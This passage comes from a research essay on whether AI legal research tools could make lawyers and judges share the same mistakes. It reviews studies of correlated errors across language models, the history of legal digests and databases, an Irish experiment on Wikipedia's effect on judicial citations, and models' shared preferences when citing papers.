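To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, and predicts from these how likely each model is to be right. They applied it to each answer option separately to account for tempting wrong answers as well. The correlation that remained between models was much smaller on both leaderboards than the earlier methods had suggested, and for some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

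This may not be a refutation, because the method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose an analyst tests only three models, near-copies that all get the same 20 questions out of 100 wrong. Difficulty would seem to explain these results completely, because they are the same as if 20 questions were impossible and 80 were trivial. The analyst then adds nine unrelated models, each of which gets a random 20% of the questions wrong. The average error rate on the 20 "impossible" questions falls from 100% to 40%. At the new estimates of difficulty, three independent models would all be wrong on only one or two questions in the whole test. The three copies are all wrong on 20, far more than difficulty can now explain.

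Jo and colleagues found this effect in real data. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on HELM, almost no correlation remained after they allowed for difficulty, even though those models probably had a lot in common. Correlation appeared among the OpenAI models as they added other companies' models. HELM as a whole may have the same problem, because its models may all come from similar training methods, so Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether HELM's models err independently. Hugging Face has a wider range of models, and they found some shared error there that difficulty doesn't explain. Those models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to the subjects they were good at.

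More data alone won't settle the argument, because Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. The analyst has to decide which causes of agreement to treat as normal. For a profession, the most useful baseline is probably its own members working without AI. If lawyers who research separately give the same wrong answer as often as the models do, the models add no new correlation. But lawyers who switch to the models will start to share a new mistake if only the models give that answer. The leaderboards can't distinguish these cases because they don't include people's answers to the same questions.

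If two products behave like the two models in the first example, their agreement gives a judge's clerk only weak evidence, whatever its cause, unless the clerk can tell that the question is hard.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a different baseline. It compares how often each pair of models gives matching wrong answers to the same question with how often the remaining models do. This accounts for tempting wrong answers, but if the remaining models are all alike, it also hides errors that they share.

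Models may also prefer certain answer letters. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that this preference was the largest pattern in 24 models' errors after overall skill, though the result depended on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for each model's habits by shuffling its wrong answers among the questions. GPT-4.1 and two Claude models still gave the same wrong answer to graduate-level science questions about twice as often as in the shuffled data (67% against 31%, and 71% against 38%). But these percentages come from only 15 and 14 questions that both models in each pair got wrong.

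### Copies, rivals and newer models

Using rival models preserves more independence than sharing one. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up a market in which ten copies of a small Meta model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The errors of honest copies had a correlation of 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, ten such copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty to hardly any more. The market was right 67.6% of the time, about the same as one copy working alone (70.2%).

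Begin and colleagues then compared four small models from different companies, this time outside the market. The average correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are worth about 2.2 independent ones, compared with 1.4 at a correlation of 0.68. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common human misconceptions, so both correlations may be higher than they would be on ordinary questions.

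The four models date from 2024. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested newer models, which also have successors now, on picking the better of two answers, and compared their choices with reference labels. The table shows its results alongside those of Begin and colleagues and a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026).

| Models | Task | Average correlation between errors |
|---|---|---|
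| Repeated runs of one small 2024 model | Pick the true answer | 0.68 |
| Four small 2024 models | Pick the true answer | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Forecast 568 real events | 0.77 |
| Five small open-weight models | Pick the better answer | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | Pick the better answer | 0.56 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the correlation depends on the task. In forecasting, for example, everyone who thinks an event is likely makes a similar error when it doesn't happen. Spiro notes that human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

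The last two rows use the same task, and they fit the pattern that stronger models share more errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, compared with about 66% for the small models. The three stronger models made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

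*Agreement Overstates Evidence* also tests whether question difficulty explains the correlation between leading models' errors, using small models to estimate how hard each question is. After this adjustment, the average correlation barely changed on one set of questions (0.465 to 0.467) and fell slightly on another (0.42 to 0.38). These results don't rule out difficulty as an explanation, because the small models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models, which makes them a poor guide to what the leading models find hard.

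Mistakes in the reference labels could also inflate the figure. Suppose two models each appear to be wrong on 8% of questions, but on 3% of questions both are right and the label is wrong. Even if their real mistakes are independent, their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.36. The paper checks the effect of wrong labels, but only for the weaker models, where it matters much less. As models improve, mislabelled questions will make up a growing share of their apparent errors, and good models will all be marked wrong on the same ones. This may explain part of the link between accuracy and shared error. It would be worth having experts re-mark the questions that every leading model gets wrong.

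### Why rival models might converge

Spiro suggests three causes, without testing them: overlapping training data, training on human preferences, and similar design.

Overlapping training data is the most obvious candidate, since every large developer trains on much of the same public internet. Cohen and colleagues' theory shows how a gap in shared data can make every model fail on the same case, but there is little direct evidence. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put questions about 300 writing systems to four families of models and found that their answers were biased in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to web text because the models differ in essentially every other respect. But rival models usually have similar designs and go through similar later training, so either of these could also be the cause. A better test would be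 to train otherwise identical models on separate bodies of text. In law, the overlap in data is probably large because there is only one public record of court decisions.

Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people, or other models standing in for them, rate highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step. The correlation between repeated runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that preference training makes a model repeat itself, but much weaker evidence that it makes rival companies' models more alike, because each comparison is between runs of one model. Two companies could each make their own model more consistent while the two models' answers became less similar.

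*Agreement Overstates Evidence* compared different models and found no such rise. After three small models received a short course of preference training, the average correlation between them fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. However, the training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, and the direction of the change depended on which models were included. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions than among those without this training. They suggest that the developers may have used similar instruction data, in which case shared data would again be the explanation.

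The evidence on design is also mixed. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same base architecture shared more errors, but many Hugging Face models are adapted from other developers' models, so models with the same architecture may also share training. Goel and colleagues compared a model that uses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, with transformers of similar size and accuracy, and concluded that design may matter less than training data and later training. Their results suggest design could matter more than that. Among the instruction-trained models, Falcon's transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with Meta's Llama transformer, compared with 0.07 for Falcon's Mamba model. But one family is too few to show that design caused the difference.

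*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of model used to grade work, but its data could not separate the three possible causes either. Overlapping training data still seems the most likely main cause, mainly because it is hard to see how it could not matter. A law firm can't do much about any of these causes. It can choose a different supplier, but it can't find out how much training data two suppliers share.

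### Tests on legal questions

The most direct legal test is *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on ten areas of law. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right and the worst got 57.7%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

The 87% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, which the paper doesn't give. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. But if the figure is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong answer, the baseline for those two models would be 67%, because the share is 50% even when their answers differ.

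The answer that most of the models chose was right 84.3% of the time. If each model had been just as accurate but their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. So correlated errors of all kinds lowered the majority's accuracy by about 14 percentage points. They also made the majority less accurate than the best single model, even though for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

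Much of this overlap must come from some questions being harder than others for every model. All 15 models answered 95 questions correctly, whereas models with the same accuracies but independent errors would all be right on only about three. Bad questions also contributed. Of the ten that the models found hardest, two depended on a document that they hadn't been given, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed doctrine, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Another turned on a 2024 constitutional ruling that was too recent for the models' training data. That is a real gap in knowledge that the models share, and it could matter in practice whenever the law has just changed.

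Manrique and colleagues also found that models clustered by ability rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which comes from the same company as Opus. They take this as a sign that stronger models reason alike, but they measured plain agreement, without CAPA's correction. Two independent models as accurate as Gemini and Opus would both be right on 79% of the questions, so they would often agree anyway.

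Models' mistakes may vary more in longer answers. *LEXam* (2025), a test based on 340 law exams, includes a review of how models failed on open questions. Flawed reasoning and references to wrong or non-existent law varied from model to model and were not tied to particular questions or topics. The review was qualitative and the models are now old, but it suggests that multiple-choice tests overstate how alike legal answers will be. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, whereas two models writing a memo could misread the same case in different ways.

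The models in the Colombian test also had no web access or other tools, so they had to answer from memory. CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé search for cases first, which could have turned up the 2024 ruling. But searching could also lead two quite different models to make the same mistake, if both found the same misleading decision.

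## Did earlier research tools change which cases lawyers and judges cited?

For most of the twentieth century, American lawyers found cases mainly through one company's index. They then moved to full-text databases, and some now also use free websites. If a shared research tool makes lawyers and judges rely on the same cases, these earlier tools should have had some detectable effect on the citations in briefs and judgments.

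### One index for American law

Law reports print decisions roughly in date order, so lawyers need a separate way to find cases on a particular question. From the 1890s, the West Publishing Company provided one with its American Digest System. West's editors summarised each point of law in a new decision and filed the summary under a topic and a numbered heading, called a key number. A lawyer used an index to find a promising key number, read the summaries under it, and looked up the cases that seemed most useful. Kuh (2008), in *Electronically Manufactured Law*, counts more than 400 topics and about 100,000 key numbers.

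Custer (2010), in *The Universe of Thinkable Thoughts Versus the Facts of Empirical Research*, discusses an example from Dan Dabney, who worked for West. Someone buys a dog that turns out to have mange, and the seller refuses a refund. Dabney expects a lawyer to see a question about the seller's implied promise that goods are fit to sell, and to look under "Sales" and then "Warranties". Custer, a law librarian, thought of dogs first. The index sent him to a heading on animals as property, where he also found useful cases. Two people with the same facts can therefore start from different headings and read different cases, though both must choose from the headings that West's editors wrote.

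Berring (2000), in *Legal Research and the World of Thinkable Thoughts*, argues that West's digest limited which legal ideas occurred to people. In the eighteenth century, William Blackstone sorted the customs of English common law into categories for his lectures at Oxford. Christopher Columbus Langdell built Harvard's first-year law courses on similar categories from 1870, and West's editors used them again for the digest. Students learned the categories, searched by them in practice, and wrote briefs and judgments in the same terms. West's editors then filed those judgments under the same headings. After a few generations, lawyers took the categories for the law itself and forgot that anyone had chosen them. Berring calls the result a world of "thinkable thoughts", a phrase he first heard from Dabney.

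Berring supports this with history and offers no measurements. It would be hard to measure directly because an argument nobody thought of leaves no record. Custer also finds a contradiction in Dabney's version. Dabney says that West creates headings only for ideas that already appear in court decisions, but also that an idea without a heading becomes unthinkable. If courts can adopt an idea before it has a heading, lawyers must have been able to think of it. Both statements could still be partly true if the index lags behind the courts. The first lawyers to try a new argument would have to find support for it without a heading, which would slow new ideas without stopping them.

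One way to test Berring's claim that the digest steered everyone towards the same ideas is to check whether lawyers and judges who used it found the same cases more often than their successors, who can search however they like.

### What full-text search changed

Lexis opened to the public in 1973, and Westlaw followed. Both let lawyers search the full text of decisions for any words they chose. Berring thinks full-text search changed little at first, because a good searcher had to guess which words judges would use, and judges had learned the old categories. Kuh expected it to matter much more and compared the two methods step by step.

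| | Print digest | Full-text database |
|---|---|---|
| How the lawyer looks for cases | Under West's topics and key numbers | With any words the lawyer chooses |
| What the lawyer knows before opening a case | Its heading and an editor's summary | A few lines around the search words |
| Cost of opening a useless case | A trip to the shelves | A few seconds |

From these differences, Kuh predicted that lawyers using databases would choose more varied legal theories for similar facts and would pursue more marginal cases and arguments. The reasoning comes from psychology experiments. In one, people understood a baffling paragraph about sorting things into groups much better if they had first seen its title, "Washing Clothes". In another, when short lines were labeled A and long lines B, people judged the lines within each group to be more alike and the two groups to be more different. A digest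 heading works like the title or the label, so two lawyers who have read the same heading and summary are more likely to read the case the same way.

The choice of legal theory can decide a case. After the US Sentencing Guidelines took effect in 1987, the Supreme Court repeatedly rejected constitutional challenges to them, including those based on the separation of powers and double jeopardy. Between 2000 and 2005, it accepted an argument based on the right to a jury trial and held that much of how courts applied the Guidelines was unconstitutional.

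Kuh's predictions are plausible, but they rest on experiments with people who were not doing legal research. Kuh found only a few direct studies, all of them small. In one, Paul Hellyer examined 180 California Supreme Court opinions from before and after databases arrived, and found that the court had not begun to cite more cases, more recent cases, or more cases from other states. But Hellyer counted citations in only one court's opinions, so his study can't show whether different lawyers were finding more varied cases.

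Databases can also have blind spots. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Supreme Court struck down laws that allowed the death penalty for the rape of a child. Neither the parties nor the Court had noticed that a 2006 federal law and a 2007 presidential order made this a capital crime under military law, though Louisiana's lawyers had good reason to look for such a law. A blogger on military justice pointed it out within days of the decision. The Court refused to rehear the case and said the military penalty did not affect its reasoning.

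Opposing lawyers and the country's highest court all missed the same statute and order. Kuh suggests that researchers may have relied on a database called "All Federal Cases", which left out military cases. Nobody has shown that this was the cause, and even a complete database of cases might not have revealed a statute or an order.

### Did lawyers and judges agree more in the age of print?

Citation stickiness is the share of a court's cited cases that at least one party had cited in a brief. *Citation Stickiness* (Bennardo and Chew, 2019) measured it in 325 federal appeals court decisions, which cited 7,552 cases in total. About 49% of those cases had appeared in a brief, and the courts added the rest.

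Bennardo and Chew found that the parties' briefs cited an average of about 72 cases per appeal, while the court cited 23. Roughly 11 of the court's 23 cases had appeared in the briefs. This overlap varied widely, from only two of the 33 cases the court cited in one appeal to all 11 in another.

Bennardo and Chew take this as a sign that something is wrong with either the lawyers' briefs or the courts' attention to them. It is also fairly reassuring about the risk of shared mistakes, because judges and their clerks were clearly doing their own research, which gave them a chance to find what both sides had missed. But some of the added cases were probably stock citations for routine points, which a court can copy from its earlier opinions without new research.

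The share of a court's citations that lawyers had already mentioned may not have changed much since legal research was done in print. Bennardo and Chew cite a study by Thomas Marvell of 112 cases argued before one state's supreme court in the year to June 1972, before Lexis opened to the public. The lawyers had mentioned a little under half of the authorities in the court's opinions. The comparison is rough because Marvell studied a different kind of court, counted other authorities as well as cases, and included oral argument.

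*Citation Stickiness, Computer-Assisted Legal Research, and the Universe of Thinkable Thoughts* (Kirschenfeld and Chew, 2021) makes a better comparison by following one court over time. It uses a sample of decisions from 1957, 1987 and 2017 by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. In 1957 lawyers had only print, by 1987 they also had Lexis and Westlaw, and by 2017 they worked mostly online. Stickiness was significantly lower in 1957 than in either later year, though it should have been highest then if the digest had led everyone to the same cases. Kirschenfeld and Chew conclude that this casts doubt on Berring's claim.

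Other changes could also have raised stickiness, the share of a court's citations that also appear in the briefs. Suppose 40 decisions would support a point equally well, and the court cites ten of them at random. If the briefs also cite ten at random, about 25% of the court's citations will match one in the briefs. If the briefs cite 20, about 50% will match, even though nobody's research method has changed. Courts with more appeals to decide may also take more of their citations straight from the briefs. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare the actual match with the match expected by chance, given how many cases the briefs cited and how many were relevant.

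Stickiness also doesn't measure whether citation across a profession is narrowing. Suppose a hundred appeals raise the same question. If the lawyers in each appeal cite four decisions cited in no other appeal, and the judge cites the same four, stickiness is 100% and the appeals cite 400 decisions in total. If instead every lawyer cites the same four decisions and every judge cites the same four others, stickiness is zero, but the appeals cite only eight decisions. A rise in stickiness after AI arrived could mean that lawyers and clerks are using the same tool, that briefs have improved, or that judges have stopped checking.

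Custer surveyed 526 lawyers and law teachers in Douglas County, Kansas, about whether they used West's digests, and 121 replied. Only 56 (46%) used the digests, and 17 (14%) used them often. All but three used more than one research tool. Custer concludes that the digest was a minor influence.

The survey is better evidence about the digest's decline than about its past influence. It dates from about 2009, when lawyers had been able to search online for decades, and it covers one county, where fewer than a quarter of those asked replied. Custer set out to test the doubts that Peter Schanck, a law librarian, had raised about the digest's influence, and Schanck suggested some of the questions. A more basic problem is that asking people which books they open can't test Berring's claim that they absorbed the categories without noticing. One question came closer to testing it, and 41 of 99 respondents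 said that they thought about areas of law in terms of their first-year courses. Custer stresses that this is a minority, but it is a large one for categories that Langdell introduced in 1870.

Together, these studies make the strong version of Berring's claim unlikely. A weaker version could still be true, in which the digest shaped how lawyers described a problem without making them cite the same cases.

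### The same search in six databases

In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) measured how much the choice of database affects what a lawyer sees. She ran 50 searches in Westlaw, Lexis Advance, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Ravel and Casetext, and recorded the first ten cases from each, for a total of 3,000 results. One search was "administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement". Each search covered only the published decisions of a particular court or group of courts. All six databases held nearly the same decisions, so almost any difference in the results had to come from how each database ranked them.

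On average, 40% of a database's top ten cases appeared in none of the other five. Another 25% appeared in two databases, 15% in three and 9.5% in four. Mart reports in the ABA Journal's *Results may vary in legal research databases* that Westlaw and Lexis, the two that lawyers had used longest, overlapped by 28%. If the two opposing lawyers in the price-fixing suit had typed the same words, one into Westlaw and the other into Lexis, they would have had about three top-ten cases in common and seen about 17 different cases between them.

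Mart's accounts differ on what share of cases nearly every database found. The paper's introduction and the summary of a shorter article, *Every Algorithm Has a POV* (Mart, 2017), both say that about 7% of cases appeared in all six databases. The paper's results section gives slightly less than 7% for "five databases and in six databases", which could mean the two groups together or each of them. The ABA Journal article has "all six" on one page and "five or six" on another. The shares for one to four databases add up to 89.5%, which leaves about 10.5% for five and six combined. That would fit 7% in all six and 3.5% in five, but the published figures are averages and some are rounded, so they can't confirm that split.

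The uncertainty hardly affects the total number of different cases. Each search has 60 places across the six databases, and a case takes up one place in every database where it appears. By Mart's figures, an average search returned about 37 different cases, compared with the ten it would have returned if all six databases had ranked cases in the same way.

Some of these differing results were irrelevant. Mart's research assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's results and 57% of Lexis' to be relevant, compared with 40% to 45% for the other four databases. The assistants agreed with each other only moderately, and they used a generous standard, counting a case as relevant if it might deserve a second look. In an earlier trial of a single search in four databases, 28 of the 40 results were returned by only one database, and 16 of those 28 were relevant. So some databases did return useful cases that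 the others missed, but a count of all unique cases overstates how many.

Rankings also changed over time. When Mart repeated the single search three years later, seven of the top ten cases on Lexis were different, although all seven had been in the database the first time. The 50 searches date from 2015, and all six companies have changed their algorithms since then.

Tools can also differ in the kind of case they return. Harvard Library Innovation Lab (2023) describes a comparison in which Westlaw and Lexis returned the classic cases in a field, while tools that display cases as a visual map returned others that were influential among practising lawyers. The two sets had little in common.

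This variety happened to protect lawyers from shared mistakes. If a misleading decision ranked high in Westlaw, a lawyer on the other side who used Lexis would probably not see it in the first ten results, and would start from other cases. The difference in ranking mattered because people rarely read far down a list. An AI system can read the first hundred results from either database, and the further down it reads, the more the two lists will overlap. The model then selects a few cases to use. If both products use the same model, or models that select cases in similar ways, they could end up with the same four cases even though their search engines still return different top tens.

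### A randomised test in the Irish courts

The best evidence that a convenient source can change what judges cite comes from an experiment with Wikipedia. In *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) chose Ireland because its legal system resembles those of England and the United States, but Wikipedia had fewer than ten articles on its cases. Law teachers and students wrote articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, which the researchers had paired so that both came from the same year and area of law and had similar numbers of past citations. The researchers randomly chose one article from each pair to publish and kept the other private. Eleven of the 77 published articles went up in 2019 and the other 66 in May 2020. The researchers counted citations until the end of 2020, so most of the articles had only about seven months to have an effect.

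| Citing court | Change in citations per case per month | Chance of so large a difference if the articles had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| All three courts | +0.122 | 7.4% |
| High Court | +0.129 | Less than 0.1% |
| Court of Appeal | −0.003 | 88.5% |
| Supreme Court | −0.005 | 93.1% |

Before the experiment, the average case received 0.52 citations a month, so the overall increase is about 23%, but this result is uncertain. In a simpler analysis that ignored the pairing, chance alone would produce a difference this large 11.7% of the time. Most researchers would not count either figure as firm evidence.

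The High Court result is much stronger. Its judges had cited each case about 0.19 times a month, so an article raised the rate by about two-thirds. The result stayed positive and statistically significant when the researchers left out each pair in turn, so no single popular case explains it. High Court citations were falling at the time, probably because of the pandemic and the courts' holidays, and in the main analysis the articles' effect was just large enough to offset the fall. Over the whole period, the increase was roughly 85 extra High Court citations for the 77 published cases.

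Thompson and colleagues think the High Court was more susceptible because its judges have less time. It hears witnesses and establishes the facts, while the two higher courts mainly review earlier decisions. It also had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts. This explanation is reasonable, but appeals also tend to involve closer questions of law, and lawyers probably research them more thoroughly.

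The articles may also have influenced how judges wrote. The researchers had the text of all 154 articles, including the unpublished ones, so they could compare the wording of each judgment with the article on the case it cited. They scored similarity from 0 to 1, giving more weight to unusual words. Publication raised the score by 0.009 to 0.015, depending on the analysis. The increase remained when they removed direct quotations from the articles, which suggests that judges or lawyers had picked up the students' own descriptions of the cases. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for citations, since chance would produce an increase this large between 3.5% and 13.7% of the time.

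The researchers could not get the lawyers' briefs, so they can't tell whether judges read Wikipedia or copied from lawyers who had. They suspect the judges or their staff read it, because the articles increased citations that supported a judge's conclusion (by 0.017 a month) and had almost no effect on citations to cases that the judge distinguished (0.001). If only the lawyers had used Wikipedia, they argue, both kinds should have risen. But judges distinguished these cases about seven times less often to begin with, so even the same percentage increase would have been tiny, and the difference doesn't settle who used Wikipedia.

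Most of the increase, 0.108 of the 0.129, came from neutral citations, in which a judge mentions a case to describe the general state of the law. Many of these citations are optional, so a shared tool has the most room to influence the judge's choice.

The experiment doesn't show that citation became less varied overall. The two decisions in each pair were about different topics, so a judge who cited one was not choosing it over the other. Judges may have cited the cases on Wikipedia in place of others, or they may have cited more cases in total.

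### Citation was already concentrated

Citation concentration, the degree to which a few sources receive most of the citations, was high long before lawyers had AI. For *The Web of Law* (2007), the law professor Thomas Smith had LexisNexis analyse citations among nearly four million American decisions. As with links between websites, a small number received a very large share and most received few. Citations were unequal even among the Irish researchers' 154 decisions, which all came from a country's highest court. Half of them had 13 neutral citations or fewer, while one had 199.

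Some of this inequality reflects importance, since a decision that settles a common question should get more citations than one about an unusual lease. But cases that are already cited often also attract more citations, because lawyers find cases by following references in other cases. Search engines can strengthen this effect. Mart reports that Ravel and Casetext both used citation counts in their rankings, and an outside study concluded that Google Scholar gave them the most weight. Suppose two equally good decisions have 11 and ten citations. If the next hundred lawyers each cite whichever ranks higher, the first will have 111 citations and the second will still have ten.

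In 2000, Berring thought the digest had constrained lawyers, but he worried more about what would replace it. He feared that search engines like Google would send people to the sources most others had visited, and that people would then mistake popularity for authority. The digest had at least listed little-known cases alongside famous ones when they concerned the same point of law.

A model that keeps recommending famous cases might only be repeating what lawyers already did. To show that AI has narrowed citation, a researcher would need to find that citations are more concentrated than they were before lawyers adopted it, for similar questions in similar courts.

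### What this suggests about a shared model

The Irish experiment suggests that AI will have the most influence on optional citations in busy courts where judges have little help. It also suggests that the change could be quick, since most of the Wikipedia articles had been online for only about seven months. A shared model could have a larger effect than Wikipedia, because a lawyer had to look up a case on Wikipedia, whereas an AI research tool can suggest cases the lawyer has never heard of.

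Researchers found less of the expected agreement between lawyers and judges in the age of print, even though Berring had described a convincing way for one index, the digest, to make a profession think alike. Similar or bigger claims about AI therefore call for caution, and they also need testing against what lawyers and judges actually cite.

A model differs from these earlier tools in ways that could strengthen or weaken its effect. The digest gave everyone the same headings in the same order, but a model's answer depends on the wording of the question, the files the lawyer supplies, and partly on chance. Two lawyers may therefore get different cases from the same product. Most of Custer's respondents used several research tools, and lawyers who keep doing so will have other ways to notice a mistake.

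West's digest and the legal databases mostly left lawyers to work out for themselves what a case meant. If a West editor misdescribed a decision in a summary, everyone who used the digest saw the same error, but a careful lawyer still had to read the decision itself before using it. A lawyer who accepts an AI tool's draft can skip that reading and lose the chance to notice a mistake.

These studies counted which cases people cited but did not check whether the cases supported the points they were cited for, so they did not measure mistakes. The Irish study comes closest, because wording from its articles seems to have ended up in some judgments, but the researchers were not testing whether judges would repeat an error. It would be hard to justify planting an error in an article that real courts might use.

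## Do language models pick the same sources?

Models from different companies, given the same list of documents, cite many of the same ones. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with scientific papers, after disguising details that might signal a paper's prestige. Nobody appears to have run the same experiment with court decisions, and a legal research tool's answer depends on what the search finds and what the model learned in training, as well as on which documents the model picks.

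### Eleven models and 120 papers

The experiment used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or a classic. The researchers wrote 120 prompts, each asking for a short review or position piece that cited at most ten of 30 papers drawn at random from the set. The prompts included each paper's real title and abstract, an invented surname for the author, and a random year, but not where the paper had appeared or how many citations it had. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each received the same prompts.

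The random lists rule out the influence of a search engine, and the disguises rule out most of the influence of reputation. The limit of ten citations forces the models to choose between papers. In a trial without the limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable preference.

As a baseline, the researchers simulated a model that picks the same number of papers from each list at random. Even then, the twelve most-cited papers received more than a tenth of the citations by chance.

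| Measure | Eleven models | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to a model's twelve favourite papers | 23.3% to 30.2% | 15.6% |
| Papers that a model never cited, out of 120 | 2 to 20 | 0 |
| Listed papers that all eleven models cited | 2.5% | 0.0005% |
| Listed papers that none of the eleven cited | 19% | About 1% |

The top figure, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, is close to the maximum. It averages about 30 citations for each of the twelve favourites, and each paper appeared in only about 30 lists, so the model must have cited its favourites nearly every time they appeared.

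Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20 of the papers, and GPT-5 never cited 19, which is also strong evidence that each model has a fixed preference. A paper has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a list and, if the model chooses at random, a one-in-three chance of being cited when it does. The chance that a given paper isn't cited is therefore 11/12 for one prompt and (11/12)^120, or about 1 in 34,000, for all 120.

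The researchers measured each model's preference for a paper as the rate at which the model cited it when it was among the options, minus the rate expected from random choice. These preferences correlated at 0.77 to 0.83 between models from the same company and at 0.63 to 0.70 between models from different companies. Two models that each chose ten papers at random from the same 30 would share 3.3 on average, but the leading models shared about twice as many. When GPT-5 mini repeated its own prompts, it picked about seven of the same ten papers, only slightly more than the leading models had in common with each other.

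Mixing the models reduces the concentration only partly. A paper with c citations is shared by c(c − 1)/2 pairs of reference lists, so the lists overlap more when citations are concentrated on fewer papers. Two random selections from different prompts would share 0.83 papers on average (10 × 10/120), while two reference lists by the average model share 1.33. Lists share 1.19 papers if the eleven models each write an equal number of them, and about 1.10 with the best mixture, which still leaves 55% of the average model's excess over random choice. That mixture uses only the three models with the weakest preferences. The best single model leaves 60%, so most of the improvement comes from avoiding the models that concentrate most, and using several models adds little.

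The models tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over papers about applications. For example, they favoured "Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features" and neglected a paper on detecting 3D objects. To check whether the models were recalling which papers scientists cite, the researchers had the models rewrite every title and abstract, then tested GPT-5 mini again. In the four cleanest rewrites, almost all the wording changed but the meaning did not, and the model's new preferences correlated with the old ones at 0.96 or more. When the researchers gave each title and abstract a different surname, year and place in the lists, the preference stayed with the text.

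GPT-5 mini was therefore responding mainly to what an abstract meant, though it could have recognised some papers from their ideas. The experiment can't show whether models have learned scientists' citing habits or reached similar judgments about what deserves a citation. A small part of the preference was arbitrary, since about 5% of the variation came from the disguised author and year, mostly the invented surnames.

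### Would experts choose the same papers?

The models' agreement would be no cause for concern if any competent reader would favour the same papers. To test this, eight researchers who knew the field made their own selections for 53 of the prompts. The twelve papers they chose most often received 18.9% of their citations, against 18.7% for random choice on these prompts. The equivalent share for the models on the same prompts was 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only listed papers, while the models also wrote text, but the models' choices were just as concentrated when they only listed papers.

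One person completed 41 of the 53 prompts. The comparison shows that this person did not share the models' preference, but it is only weak evidence about how much experts differ from each other. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that the experts could have had an undetected preference up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's.

The experts' choices probably looked random because every prompt gave the same broad topic, "Knowledge distillation or model compression in deep learning", so almost any of the 30 papers would have been suitable. The models' preference for core methods may be sensible in a general review, and nobody judged whose reference lists were better. Lawyers ask much narrower questions, and different ones each time, so relevance should determine more of the choice, except for optional citations.

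The experiment covers only one scientific topic and tests only how models choose among documents they already have. The second limit is also a strength, because the experiment shows that rival models can converge even when the search doesn't favour particular papers.

### When model-written papers join the pool

In a second experiment, the researchers ran the task for twelve rounds with eight models from OpenAI and Google. They left out the Claude models because those kept citing more than ten papers. After each round, the 120 papers a model had written were added to the pool for the next round, and each prompt still included 30 papers drawn at random from it. By the last round, the pool held 1,440 papers, of which 120 were real.

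| Average over the eight models | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Real papers in a list of 30 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a model cites a real paper it sees | 33% | 63% |
| Real papers' share of all citations | 100% | 15.6% |

If the models chose at random, they would cite each real paper they saw about 32% of the time, however rare real papers were. Instead, they became more likely to cite each one as real papers became rarer, although real papers as a group received far fewer citations.

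Competition explains part of this. If a model prefers real papers, they compete mainly with each other for the ten places, so each does better in lists with fewer real papers. The researchers confirmed this by comparing lists within the same round. In the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper in a list lowered another real paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points. But rarity can't explain everything. When half the pool was real, models cited real and model-written papers about equally often. Later generations of model-written papers also attracted fewer citations than the first, which made the real ones stand out more.

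Each model also favoured some of the model-written papers over others, but these preferences were much less correlated between models (0.20) than preferences among the real papers (0.68).

The parallel with law is loose. Lawyers cite rulings, which judges may write with help from AI, but they don't cite each other's briefs as authorities. Legal search engines that rank cases by citations can make a cited case more likely to appear in later results, but in the experiment, citing a paper never had this effect on later lists.

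### What a model remembers

A legal research tool can narrow its sources through the model's memory, retrieval, and the final choice of cases to cite. Each of these can favour famous or higher-court decisions. This is often correct, because some of those decisions are binding, but it can also exclude a lesser-known decision that fits the facts better.

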